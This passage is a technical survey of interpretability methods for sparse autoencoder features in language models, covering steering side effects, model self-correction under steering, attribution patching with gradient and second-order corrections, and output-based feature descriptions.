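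Gemma-2-2B provides a cleaner case. Steering a similar feature at −200 reduced answers with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised answers dominated by "we" from 5.6% to 100%. The text was almost as varied as normal, and 88.9% of the answers were intact. The change of voice is real, but it came from steering against the feature, and the label already predicts fewer disclaimers in that direction. The model may fall back on "we" when something disrupts its usual answer. At least 61% of the answers contained both a disclaimer and "we", so "we" had not simply replaced the disclaimer.

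The study therefore has one result that contradicts a feature's label, but the text in that case is mostly damaged. A second result, in good text, is partly consistent with its label. A search of the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features found only one more candidate, and it was broken text. Qwen's answers were already degenerating at the strengths needed to change its style. How often labels fail in this way is still unknown.

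### Three features at once

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features, labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos", both separately and together. With any one of them suppressed at a strength of −500, the model could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre. When all three were suppressed, some answers kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with invented codes, such as "Tomato Vc. 100+" in a list of ingredients. A strict search for such codes flagged 7 of 72 answers. The researchers conclude that the model can do without any one of these features but needs at least some of them to fill its sentences with sensible content.

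To test whether any three features would produce the codes, they tried five other sets matched on total length. None produced the codes in 360 answers. These sets caused other kinds of damage, and the usual checks flagged between 8% and 54% of their answers, compared with 4% for the original three.

The joint edit is also longer than a single edit with the same coefficient, so some of its apparent effect comes from its strength. Three nearly perpendicular edits of 500 add up to one of about 955. When the researchers suppressed the philosophy-of-mind feature alone at −1000, they found codes in 1 of 90 answers, a lower rate than for the three together, but the confidence intervals overlapped. In Llama-3.1-8B, the joint edit at the negative end was not clearly worse than a single edit of the same length.

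This kind of suppression also can't support the conclusion that the model needs these features. The philosophy-of-mind feature had an average activation of about 12 in answers with the philosophical vocabulary, and apparently close to zero in answers to practical requests. If its decoder direction has a length of about 1, a coefficient of −500 subtracts roughly 40 times the feature's usual contribution to a philosophical answer, and it subtracts the same amount from recipes, where the feature contributes almost nothing. To test necessity properly, one would set the three activations to zero. The suppression experiment shows that large pushes along these directions can ruin a recipe, but pushes of that size are questionable evidence because the model never produces such activations by itself.

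### Random directions

Adding a random vector of the same size shows how much damage comes from distortion alone. The table compares the conditions in Qwen3-1.7B. A length ratio of 1.5 means steering made the activation vectors 1.5 times as long on average, and the cosine measures how similar their directions are before and after steering.

| | One feature, −1000 | Three features, −500 each | Random direction, −1000 |
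|---|---|---|---|
| Length ratio | 1.57 | 1.50 | 1.58 |
| Cosine with the original | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Flagged by the usual checks | 4.4% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Answers with invented codes | 1 of 90 | 7 of 72 | 6 of 2,400 |

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen infer that the direction of the push matters as well as its size. This is convincing for the invented codes. The difference also holds within a single request, where codes appeared in 4 of 12 recipes after joint suppression and 2 of 400 after random pushes. But the random pushes also reduced the variety of vocabulary by a third, and the usual checks flagged the resulting answers twice as often as those in the other conditions. The Qwen results therefore don't support a general claim that feature directions do more damage than random ones.

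The evidence for this is stronger in the other models. In Gemma-2-2B, amplifying three features broke 58.3% of the answers to practical requests, compared with 1.7% for random perturbations of the same size. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing either one or three features cut the variety of vocabulary to less than a third of normal, while matched random perturbations left it at 0.90.

### Side effects

Steering can produce the intended behaviour in fluent text and still change something else. Anthropic's *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias, each with two bias evaluations and two tests of general ability. Steering could be useful within a "sweet spot" of moderate strengths, but outside it the model's abilities declined. Steering also had effects beyond the intended target, and a feature's effect did not always match the contexts that activated it.

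Steering can lower a bias score without changing the intended behaviour. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* found that steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models, a difference that was not visible in the aggregate scores. Goyal and Daumé recommend checking whether steering preserves fluency, unrelated abilities and behaviour closely related to the target, and whether that related behaviour survives on different kinds of input. For example, if someone steers a model to stop refusing harmless requests, a related check is whether it still refuses harmful ones.

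Researchers usually discover the side effects of steering a feature by steering it and observing what changes. Duan tried to predict them from properties known beforehand, such as how crowded the feature's decoder direction is, which other features are active alongside it, and how strongly its direction points to particular output tokens. Duan tested 300 features in each of four models, adding 1.0 times the decoder direction at the final token.

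Duan measured stability and collateral. Stability is high if the edit changes the model's logits along the same line in different texts, and it equals 1 if the changes are exactly parallel or exactly opposite. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the logits. Duan then trained a statistical model on some of the features to predict which of the others would be clean or messy, and steered both groups on fresh texts.

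| Model | Stability, predicted clean vs messy | Collateral, predicted clean vs messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 vs 0.538 | 3.49 vs 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 vs 0.803 | 0.68 vs 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 vs 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 vs 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 vs 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 vs 0.281 |

The predictions were better than chance in every model, but they helped with both measures only in GPT-2 Small, where the result for collateral is not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. The reduction of about a quarter in Llama-3.1-8B is perhaps the most useful result in practice. The best single predictor varied by model. It was crowding in GPT-2 Small, which fits the idea that a push along a crowded direction also moves its neighbours, but not in the larger models.

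These side effects also come from small edits. The coefficient was 1.0, while Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used coefficients in the hundreds in Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2 Small, the advantage in collateral had already weakened at 2.0, so the predictions may not hold at strengths that visibly change a model's behaviour.

A researcher can also change the steering vector. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) used an SAE to measure which features a steering vector changes, then constructed vectors that change a chosen feature with fewer side effects. Overall, these vectors balanced effect and coherence better than the features' own decoder directions. So although the decoder direction is a natural choice for testing a feature, it may not be the best one for control.

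### Models that correct themselves

A steered model sometimes breaks off a faulty answer and starts again. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and academic topics while steering them with unrelated features. In one example, they steered Llama-3.3-70B with a feature for body positions while it explained how to calculate probability. The model wrote about standing and sitting, stated that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly correct explanation while the steering was still on.

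The researchers adjusted the steering strength for each feature until first attempts averaged 30 out of 100 for relevance. Llama-3.3-70B then restarted explicitly in 7.4% of its answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in less than 1%, and there were no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering. The larger model's SAE came from layer 50, but the researchers steered at layer 33 because this gave better results. This complicates the comparison between models, although vectors derived from Wikipedia texts gave a similar improvement rate of 3.6%.

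Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths, because weak interventions left little to correct and strong ones made the text too repetitive for the model to recover. Using the same strength for every feature reduced the peak rate of restarts to 2.7%, because that strength was too high for some features and too low for others.

Reading off-topic text is enough to prompt a restart, which explains much of the evidence without assuming that the model detects the interference in its own activations. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic beginnings to the same model without steering, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. The relevance of the text after a correction is harder to explain. Under continued steering, this text scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 when the model continued from an on-topic passage of the same length and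 8.7 when it had no such passage. The model's own correction may be a more helpful context than a generic passage, or other internal mechanisms may be involved.

Some features seem to contribute to the restarts. When the researchers set 26 features associated with self-correction to zero, the restart rate fell from 7.4% to 5.5%. Removing random features matched on frequency and strength did not reduce successful corrections.

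The score of a long answer therefore combines the intervention's direct effect with the model's response to it. Explicit restarts, at a rate of 3.8%, would barely change most averages, but a model could also drift back to the topic without saying so. Scoring the first few tokens separately from the rest of the answer would help distinguish a weak effect from one that the model later corrected.

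## How well do gradients estimate a feature's effect?

Exact ablation needs a separate run of the model for each feature at each token. If 200 features are active on each token of a 100-token text, that means 20,000 runs. Gradients give an estimate for all of them from a single backward pass. The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly with the feature's activation, but in real networks the response is often nonlinear.

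### From a slope to an effect

The gradient ∇F is a vector of slopes, one for each entry of the activation vector. Each slope is the rate at which the output metric F changes as that entry increases. For a small edit, multiplying each entry's change by its slope and adding up the results gives nearly the right change in F. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

F(h + edit) ≈ F(h) + edit · ∇F(h).

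The effect D is F(h + edit) − F(h), so

D ≈ edit · ∇F(h).

Researchers call this estimate attribution patching. It approximates activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value on another input. If feature j has activation z_j on this input and z_j′ on the other, the edit is (z_j′ − z_j) d_j and the estimate is

(z_j′ − z_j) (d_j · ∇F).

Zero ablation sets z_j′ = 0, so the estimate is −z_j (d_j · ∇F). If the edit covers several tokens, the total estimate is the sum of the estimates for each token.

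The toy feature A has direction (1, 0) and activation 3. If the metric is twice the first entry of the activation vector, the gradient is (2, 0) everywhere, so the estimated effect of removing A, −3 × 2 = −6, is exact. If the metric is the square of the first entry, the gradient changes as A is removed. At the original activation vector, (3.2, 1.1), the gradient is (6.4, 0), so the estimate is −19.2, while the true effect is −10.2.

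### Why one backward pass is enough

A single backward pass computes ∇F at every token by applying the chain rule layer by layer, starting from the output. Multiplying the gradient by the decoder matrix gives d_j · ∇F for every feature in the dictionary, and multiplying each result by the feature's change in activation gives its estimated effect. Estimating the effects of zero ablation for all features therefore takes one forward and one backward pass. Estimates for patching need a second forward pass to find the activations on the other input.

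Gradients save the most computation when the units are fine-grained. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt. Exact patching would need a separate forward pass for each activation on each prompt, and researchers usually want an average over many prompts.

### What could change the output, and what did

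The slope d_j · ∇F measures how much the metric would change if the feature's activation rose by one unit. The slope times the activation estimates how much the feature contributes to the metric on this input. The table shows three invented features at the end of an American letter, with the logit difference between "ise" and "ize" as the metric.

| Feature | Activation | Slope | Estimated effect of removal | Estimated effect of adding 1 |
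|---|---|---|---|---|
| British spelling | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Formal letters | 6 | 0.01 | −0.06 | +0.01 |
| British place names | 2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | +0.4 |

The British-spelling feature has the steepest slope but contributes nothing, because it is inactive. The feature for formal letters has the highest activation but contributes little. Ranking by slope is therefore useful for finding features to steer with, while ranking by slope times activation is useful for finding features that shaped this output. Zhao similarly counts a feature as a positive contributor only if it is active and has a large positive slope.

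### Saturation

Take again a right token with one serious rival, and let the margin between their logits be 2a − 2, where a is a feature's activation. The probability of the right token is then

F = sigmoid(2a − 2),

where sigmoid is the earlier formula that turns a margin into a probability.

With a = 4, the margin is 6 and the probability is 0.998. Removing the feature lowers the margin to −2 and the probability to 0.119, a change of −0.878. But the slope at a = 4 is only 0.0049, because the probability is already close to 1 and barely changes with the margin there. The gradient estimate is therefore 0.0049 × (−4) = −0.020, which is more than 40 times too small. Someone who ranked features by this estimate would probably discard the feature that the answer depends on.

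If the metric is the margin itself, the slope is 2 everywhere, so the estimate of −8 is exact. Logit differences avoid saturation at the output, which is another reason to prefer them to probabilities, but no choice of metric removes saturation inside the network.

Gradients can't estimate a feature's effect on some metrics. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) gives the example of the KL divergence, which measures how far the edited model's probabilities are from the original ones. The KL divergence is zero before any edit and can never be negative, so the unedited model is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero, and every feature would get a score of zero.

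### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the starting point with the average slope along the path to the edited activation. In the sigmoid example, we can estimate this average by dividing the path from 4 to 0 into four equal parts and averaging the slopes at their midpoints.

| Activation | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.393 | 0.393 |

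The average slope is 0.2225, and multiplying it by −4 gives −0.890, close to the true effect of −0.878. With more points the estimate approaches the exact effect, because the total change in a smooth function equals its average slope times the change in its input. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass.

This guarantee holds only if each feature moves alone. Moving all the features in a layer together takes far less compute, but the slopes along the path then also reflect changes in the other features. Suppose the metric is F = ab, with both activations equal to 1. Removing either feature alone changes F by −1, and the plain gradient gives this value. If both activations shrink to zero together, the average slope for each is 0.5, so each feature's score is −0.5. These scores add up to the effect of removing both features, but each is only half the effect of removing that feature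 alone.

### From edges to sparse feature circuits

In an early test, Syed and colleagues found that gradient estimates agreed only weakly with exact patching (R² = 0.27). They scored edges, the connections between components such as attention heads, in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, mostly because the points were scattered. Syed and colleagues infer from this slope that gradients exaggerate effects about twofold, but that is doubtful. The slope of a least-squares fit is the correlation (here about 0.52) times the ratio of the two spreads, so the two sets of scores were about equally spread out. Gradients did exaggerate the effects of the outlying edges they examined more closely. Even so, ranking edges by the gradient estimates recovered known circuits better overall than the leading method based on exact patching.

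Sparse features gave better results. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, the blocks of neurons in each layer) and the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They treated every feature activation and every reconstruction error as part of the model's computation, then looked for the ones that determine the form of a verb. The method has four steps:

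1. Run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and record all feature activations.
2. Compute the gradient of the metric, here the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is".
3. Multiply each gradient by the difference in activation, average over examples, and keep the features and errors whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold.
4. Estimate the effects of the connections between them in a similar way, and keep the strong ones.

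The result is a sparse feature circuit, a graph of features that together account for a behaviour. Marks and colleagues compared estimates with exact effects on 30 inputs. Plain gradients were generally accurate, but they underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early layers of the residual stream. Integrated gradients with ten steps was clearly better there, so they used it for their experiments. The compute it needs grows with the number of steps and the depth of the model but not with the number of features, because their version moves all the features in a layer together. Its scores can therefore include interactions between those features, like the one in the example with F = ab. Later work on sparse feature circuits, such as *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025), also relies on attribution patching.

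Real interventions then supported the selection. When Marks and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value, fewer than 100 features and errors preserved most of the model's performance on verb agreement. When they used neurons instead of features, they needed about 1,500 to preserve half of the performance. In another test, they trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They then ablated the features in the classifier's circuit that a human judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

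### GradSAE

Researchers could also choose features by activation alone, without a gradient. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests how much the gradient adds. Its method, GradSAE, scores each feature by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the model's answer and averaging over tokens, then keeps the features with positive scores. The product of activation and gradient is the attribution patching estimate for zero ablation with the sign reversed.

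One experiment tested Gemma 2 9B Instruct on questions about short passages, using only questions that the model answered correctly. The highest-ranked features were then zeroed at every token, and the experiment measured how often the answer still matched exactly.

| Features removed | 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by activation | 94.8% | 91.8% | 85.5% | 75.4% |
| Ranked by GradSAE | 80.5% | 51.2% | 39.5% | 37.8% |

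Gradients help a great deal in finding influential features. Removing a single feature chosen by GradSAE spoiled about one answer in five, compared with one in twenty for a feature chosen by activation alone. Removing the lowest-ranked features left at least 98% of answers intact under either method, so activation alone was just as good at finding features that could be removed safely.

The comparison somewhat favors GradSAE, because its ranking uses the answer whose loss the experiment then measures, while the ranking by activation doesn't use the output. The benefit for steering was also much smaller. Shu and colleagues replaced a question's top features with those from another question about the same passage. When they replaced ten features, the model gave the other question's answer in 8.0% of cases if the features were ranked by GradSAE and 4.6% if they were ranked by activation alone.

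### Repairing the gradient inside the network

Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which attribution patching misses important components, and their method AtP* addresses both.

In the first situation, attention is saturated. An attention head compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from other tokens, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. If one token already receives nearly all the weight, small changes in a query or key barely change the weights, but a full patch might shift the attention to another token. AtP* therefore computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

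The other problem is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, with opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by just 5%, the estimated total is 0.025, which is 20 times too small. AtP* addresses this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. When the blocked layer carries part of the indirect effect, the two effects no longer nearly cancel, so the component no longer looks unimportant.

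Kramár and colleagues report that plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried and that AtP* improved on it significantly. Zhang and Wang (2026) later measured this improvement on Pythia-410M in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. Their version of AtP* reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads and from 35.2% to 33.8% for neurons. But they had to reimplement the method, and their description of it differs from the original. They describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, and list the compute required as equal to that of plain attribution patching. Their comparison may therefore understate how well AtP* performs.

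The correction for attention is specific to queries and keys. A feature in the residual stream can feed many attention heads at once, so the correction would need to be extended to handle it. GradDrop applies to features more directly because it changes only the gradient.

*RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with coefficients computed by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the value of the metric and passes it back through the network as "relevance". Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. For instance, if a unit with relevance 5 receives 6 from one input and 4 from another, those inputs get relevance 3 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, and each type of layer has its own rules. Zhang and Wang credit RelP with more faithful circuits but leave it out of their comparison because it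 scores units at a different level of detail. Its scores also have a different meaning, since a feature's share of the total is not guaranteed to equal the change in the metric when that feature is removed.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang keep the gradient and add the next term of the Taylor expansion. Write δ for the edit and H for the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. The exact effect is

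D = δ · ∇F + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

The first term is the attribution patching estimate, and ½ δᵀHδ is the leading part of its error. If the Hessian changes smoothly along the path, the remaining error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ is the fastest rate at which the Hessian changes. Halving the edit δ therefore cuts the leading error to a quarter and the bound on the remaining error to an eighth.

For an activation vector with 4,096 entries, H has almost 17 million, but the correction doesn't require computing them all. Differentiating the dot product of the gradient and δ, with δ held fixed, gives the vector Hδ, and half its dot product with δ is the correction. For removing feature j, the correction is ½ z_j² (d_jᵀH d_j). A single calculation can't cover every feature, because applying H to the sum of all the edits would mix in interactions between features.

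The correction is exact for the squared metric from the beginning of the section because a square has the same second derivative everywhere. The gradient estimate was −19.2 and the second derivative is 2, so the correction is ½ × (−3)² × 2 = 9. Adding this to the gradient estimate gives −10.2, which is the true effect.

The second-order correction still leaves a large error for the sigmoid. At a = 4 the second derivative is −0.0098, so the correction is −0.079 and the estimate moves from −0.020 to −0.098, still far from the true effect of −0.878. The curvature at the saturated end of the path does not measure how steeply the function falls in the middle.

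For such cases, Zhang and Wang divide the edit into K equal steps and estimate each step's effect from the gradient and the correction at its start. In the sigmoid example with K = 4, the steps start at 4, 3, 2 and 1 and contribute −0.010, −0.069, −0.370 and −0.500, for a total of −0.949. The bound on the remainder shrinks as 1/K², while the computation grows in proportion to K. But in this example, integrated gradients came closer to the true effect (−0.890) with half as many backward passes.

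### How much the correction helps

Zhang and Wang tested the method on language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. One task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, and another is to complete factual statements. The table shows the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

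| Model and task | Plain gradient | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too expensive |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too expensive |

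The five-step correction removed most of the error on the name task in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B. It needs ten backward passes per head, the same as integrated gradients with ten steps. In nine comparisons, the two methods were statistically tied in seven, and the five-step correction did better in the other two. The one-step correction more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M, where the edits were too large for a single Taylor step.

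For facts, both methods left large errors. This is odd because integrated gradients moved one head at a time here, and in that case it should converge on the exact effect with enough steps. On the name task in Pythia-410M, raising the number of steps also didn't reduce the error, which was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. Some of the remaining error therefore probably has a source other than too few steps.

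In the name task, an attention head in GPT-2 Small that detects repeated words has a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads. The plain gradient estimate was only 0.174, which ranked the head 27th, so a researcher looking for the 20 most important heads would have missed it. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, within the top 20.

### A warning score

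The size of the correction also indicates when to distrust the original estimate. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |δ · ∇F|),

which is the absolute correction divided by the absolute gradient estimate. Despite the name, a high score means that the estimate is unreliable. Near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate itself. The attention head from GPT-2 Small scores 1.32, and the sigmoid example about 4. Both are far above 0.3, one of the thresholds Zhang and Wang use.

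On Pythia-410M, the score was used to look for estimates that were off by more than 50%. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of them but flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. The score was much more accurate when the quarter of components with the smallest edits or effects was excluded.

Zhang and Wang recommend screening all components with plain gradients and correcting only those with a high score R. They report 97% of the benefit for 28% of the computation. This saving seems inconsistent with the definition of R, which already contains the one-step correction, so anyone who has computed R for a component can apply that correction with no extra computation. Selecting components by R saves work only if the selected ones then get a method that needs more computation, such as the multi-step correction or an exact intervention.

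### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error in gradient estimates to the rest of the network rather than to the component being patched. For neurons, they compared the curvature of the output metric with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. The metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large across three models, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based on the activation function alone gave errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction.

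This evidence is weaker than it looks. If a neuron has input u and output f(u), the chain rule gives the curvature of the metric with respect to u as

F′ f″(u) + F″ f′(u)²,

where F′ and F″ are the slope and curvature of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. The neuron's own contribution is F′ f″(u), but the comparison uses f″(u) without the factor F′. A mismatch in size is then unsurprising, and so is the failure of the correction.

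Their own results also suggest that a neuron's own activation function accounts for much of the gradient's error. In Pythia-410M, the median error of the plain gradient was 35.2% for edits to a neuron's input and only 4.3% for edits to its output. Both edits pass through the same later layers, but only the edit to the input also passes through the activation function.

The choice of metric mattered less than the sigmoid example might suggest. For 128 neurons in the same model, the plain gradient's error was 33.3% for a single logit, 38.9% for a logit difference and 40.9% for a probability, with overlapping confidence intervals. Changing one neuron rarely moves the model from near certainty to a wrong answer.

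### Does the encoder add curvature?

Most of these tests used attention heads and neurons. Zhang and Wang suggest that an SAE's encoder, which is nonlinear, could be a further source of curvature, and they leave its size to future work. For an edit along a decoder direction, it adds none. If feature j moves from z_j to t while everything else in the SAE stays the same, the activation vector becomes

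x + (t − z_j) d_j.

This is a straight line in t, because the encoder runs only before the edit, to supply z_j. It is also a straight line if the new value comes from another input, because the encoder computes both activations and the researcher subtracts one from the other. All the curvature therefore comes from the layers after the edit. In this respect a feature resembles a neuron's output rather than its input, and plain gradients were fairly accurate for neuron outputs.

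The software has to treat the reconstruction error as a constant when it computes gradients. Marks and colleagues point out that if it instead recomputes the error as x − x̂ while differentiating, any change in the reconstruction x̂ produces an equal and opposite change in the error. The two changes cancel, and every feature gets a gradient of zero.

Zhang and Wang ran one test on SAE features, reported in an appendix. It covered about 2,500 features in each of layers 5 and 9 of GPT-2 Small, on 50 prompts from the name task. Plain gradient estimates had a correlation of 0.9999 with the exact effects in layer 5 and 0.9996 in layer 9. The second-order correction reduced the average error by 81.5% in layer 5 and 85.5% in layer 9, but that error was already small.

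This result is encouraging for ranking features by gradient, but it comes from one small model and one task. The test included every feature with an effect above 0.00000001, so most of the effects may have been tiny. A few large effects can also dominate a correlation. The relative error for the most important features would be more informative, as would results from early layers, where Marks and colleagues found the largest underestimates.

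An encoder adds curvature when the metric is the activation of a later-layer feature, as it is for the connections in a feature circuit. Suppose the later feature's activation is max(0, u), and u is −1. Raising u by 3 turns the feature on, with an activation of 2, but the slope at u = −1 is zero, so the gradient predicts no change.

TopK encoders, which keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features, further complicate gradient estimates because a feature whose score rises can push another one out. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) finds that predictions of later activations improve greatly after estimating how an edit changes every feature's score and then selecting the top features again. It is not yet known whether this also leads to more faithful circuits.

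### Spending a few exact measurements

Zhao recommends treating gradient scores as a shortlist of candidates for ablation or patching. Kramár and colleagues do the same, starting with the highest estimates and working down. These checks remove false positives, but a saturated feature with a true effect of −0.878 and an estimate of −0.020 would not reach the top of the list. Kramár and colleagues look for such cases by patching random groups of the remaining components. If these groups have little effect, large missed effects are less likely, and the method gives a statistical bound on their size.

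Measuring some components exactly can also improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observed that the errors for different components on a prompt tend to have the same sign. They measure a representative sample exactly, find the median error and add it to the estimates for all unmeasured components. For example, if the sampled estimates were typically 0.03 too low, they would raise the remaining estimates by 0.03. They spend the rest of the budget on exact measurements of the components with the largest estimates.

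For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, because a shift based only on the components with the largest estimates made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

Errors also recur across prompts, so averaging over more text does not necessarily remove them. In two Qwen models, Zhang and colleagues used exact measurements on some prompts to correct the average estimates for attention heads on other prompts. The correction reduced the error by 75% to 79% for factual completion, but in one model it increased the error on the name task by 52%. They have not tried the method on sparse features, where it would save the most computation.

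## What do scores based on the model's output measure?

A researcher has to choose an output metric before she can measure a feature's effect by ablation, steering or gradients, and if the feature is unfamiliar, she may not know which tokens to watch. She can instead search the whole vocabulary for tokens that the feature makes more likely, and use those tokens as a description of the feature and the size of the increase as a score.

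*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on text about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it promotes the concept of war in the model's output. Together, these facts suggest that the feature helps to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A label based only on the activating texts would miss this role.

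### Two ways to find the tokens

The term z_j d_j that an active feature adds to the residual stream reaches the end of the model unless later layers cancel it. VocabProj, the first of two methods in the paper, treats the decoder direction as if it were the final activation vector:

w = W_U LayerNorm(d_j).

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies after its last layer, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and w is the resulting list of logits. Reading an internal vector as scores over the vocabulary in this way is called the logit lens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens to another language model, which writes a description.

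VocabProj is computed from the weights alone, without running the model or intervening on it. It therefore captures the effect the decoder direction would have if it went straight to the output, and misses how later layers respond to the feature. Suppose a feature's direction directly raises the logit of "ise" by 2, but a later layer responds to the feature by lowering "ise" by 2 and raising "ising" by 3. VocabProj would list "ise", although turning the feature up promotes only "ising".

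TokenChange, the second method, would find "ising". It runs the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens, runs it again with the feature clamped to a high value, and averages the change in each token's logit over all positions. The same describing model then receives the 20 tokens whose logits rise most and the 20 whose logits fall most. TokenChange intervenes on the model, so it has the usual difficulties of choosing how strongly to clamp the feature.

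The two methods often give similar descriptions, but VocabProj is less reliable in early layers. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that in these layers the projected tokens often resemble the tokens that activate the feature. One likely reason is that the Gemma models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. A direction that represents "primary" near the input will therefore project onto "primary", regardless of how later layers use it.

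Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that both methods take far less computation than searching a text collection for activating examples, even for all the MLP features of Gemma-2-2B. The estimate is right for VocabProj, since one matrix multiplication covers every feature. It looks too low for TokenChange, because it includes only about eight runs over the 32 passages, while every feature needs its own amplified run. A search of the collection covers all features at once, and the collection they assume is about 3,000 times as long as the 32 passages. TokenChange therefore takes less computation than the search only for up to about 3,000 features.

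### Testing the descriptions

Gur-Arieh and colleagues test separately how well a description predicts what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output.

In the input-based test, a language model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The test takes the feature's highest activation on any token in each sentence, and the description passes if the average of these is higher for the first five sentences than for the other five.

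In the output-based test, the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think" while the feature is clamped at two positive and two negative values. The researchers repeat this with two random features. A language model then picks which of the three sets of texts best fits the feature's description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The researchers choose clamping values separately for each feature so that the next-token probabilities change by a fixed amount, which makes features easier to compare than if they all had the same coefficient.

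For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, descriptions written from activating texts passed the output-based test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange. The table gives the percentage pass rates for two other sets of SAE features.

| Source of the description | Llama-3.1-8B, MLP: input test | Llama-3.1-8B, MLP: output test | GPT-2 Small, residual stream: input test | GPT-2 Small, residual stream: output test |
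|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| VocabProj | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 |
| All three, one description from the combined evidence | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.2 |
| All three descriptions joined together | 39.1 | 55.5 | 42.4 | 46.9 |

Activating texts are clearly better for predicting what activates a feature. The output-based methods' advantage on the output test is less general than the Gemma result suggests. VocabProj scored slightly below activating texts in both of these cases, and most differences between single methods are within the 2 to 3 point margins of error.

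Combining the evidence helped more consistently. For GPT-2 Small, it raised the pass rate on the input test from 44.4% to 60.4%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that some of this gain may come from longer descriptions. A longer description gives the sentence writer more words to use, and a single activating token can be enough to pass.

Among 100 Gemma features that had passed both tests, the descriptions from activating texts and from VocabProj were similar for 41%. For 23%, the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the VocabProj description was a broader version of the one from activating texts. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation.

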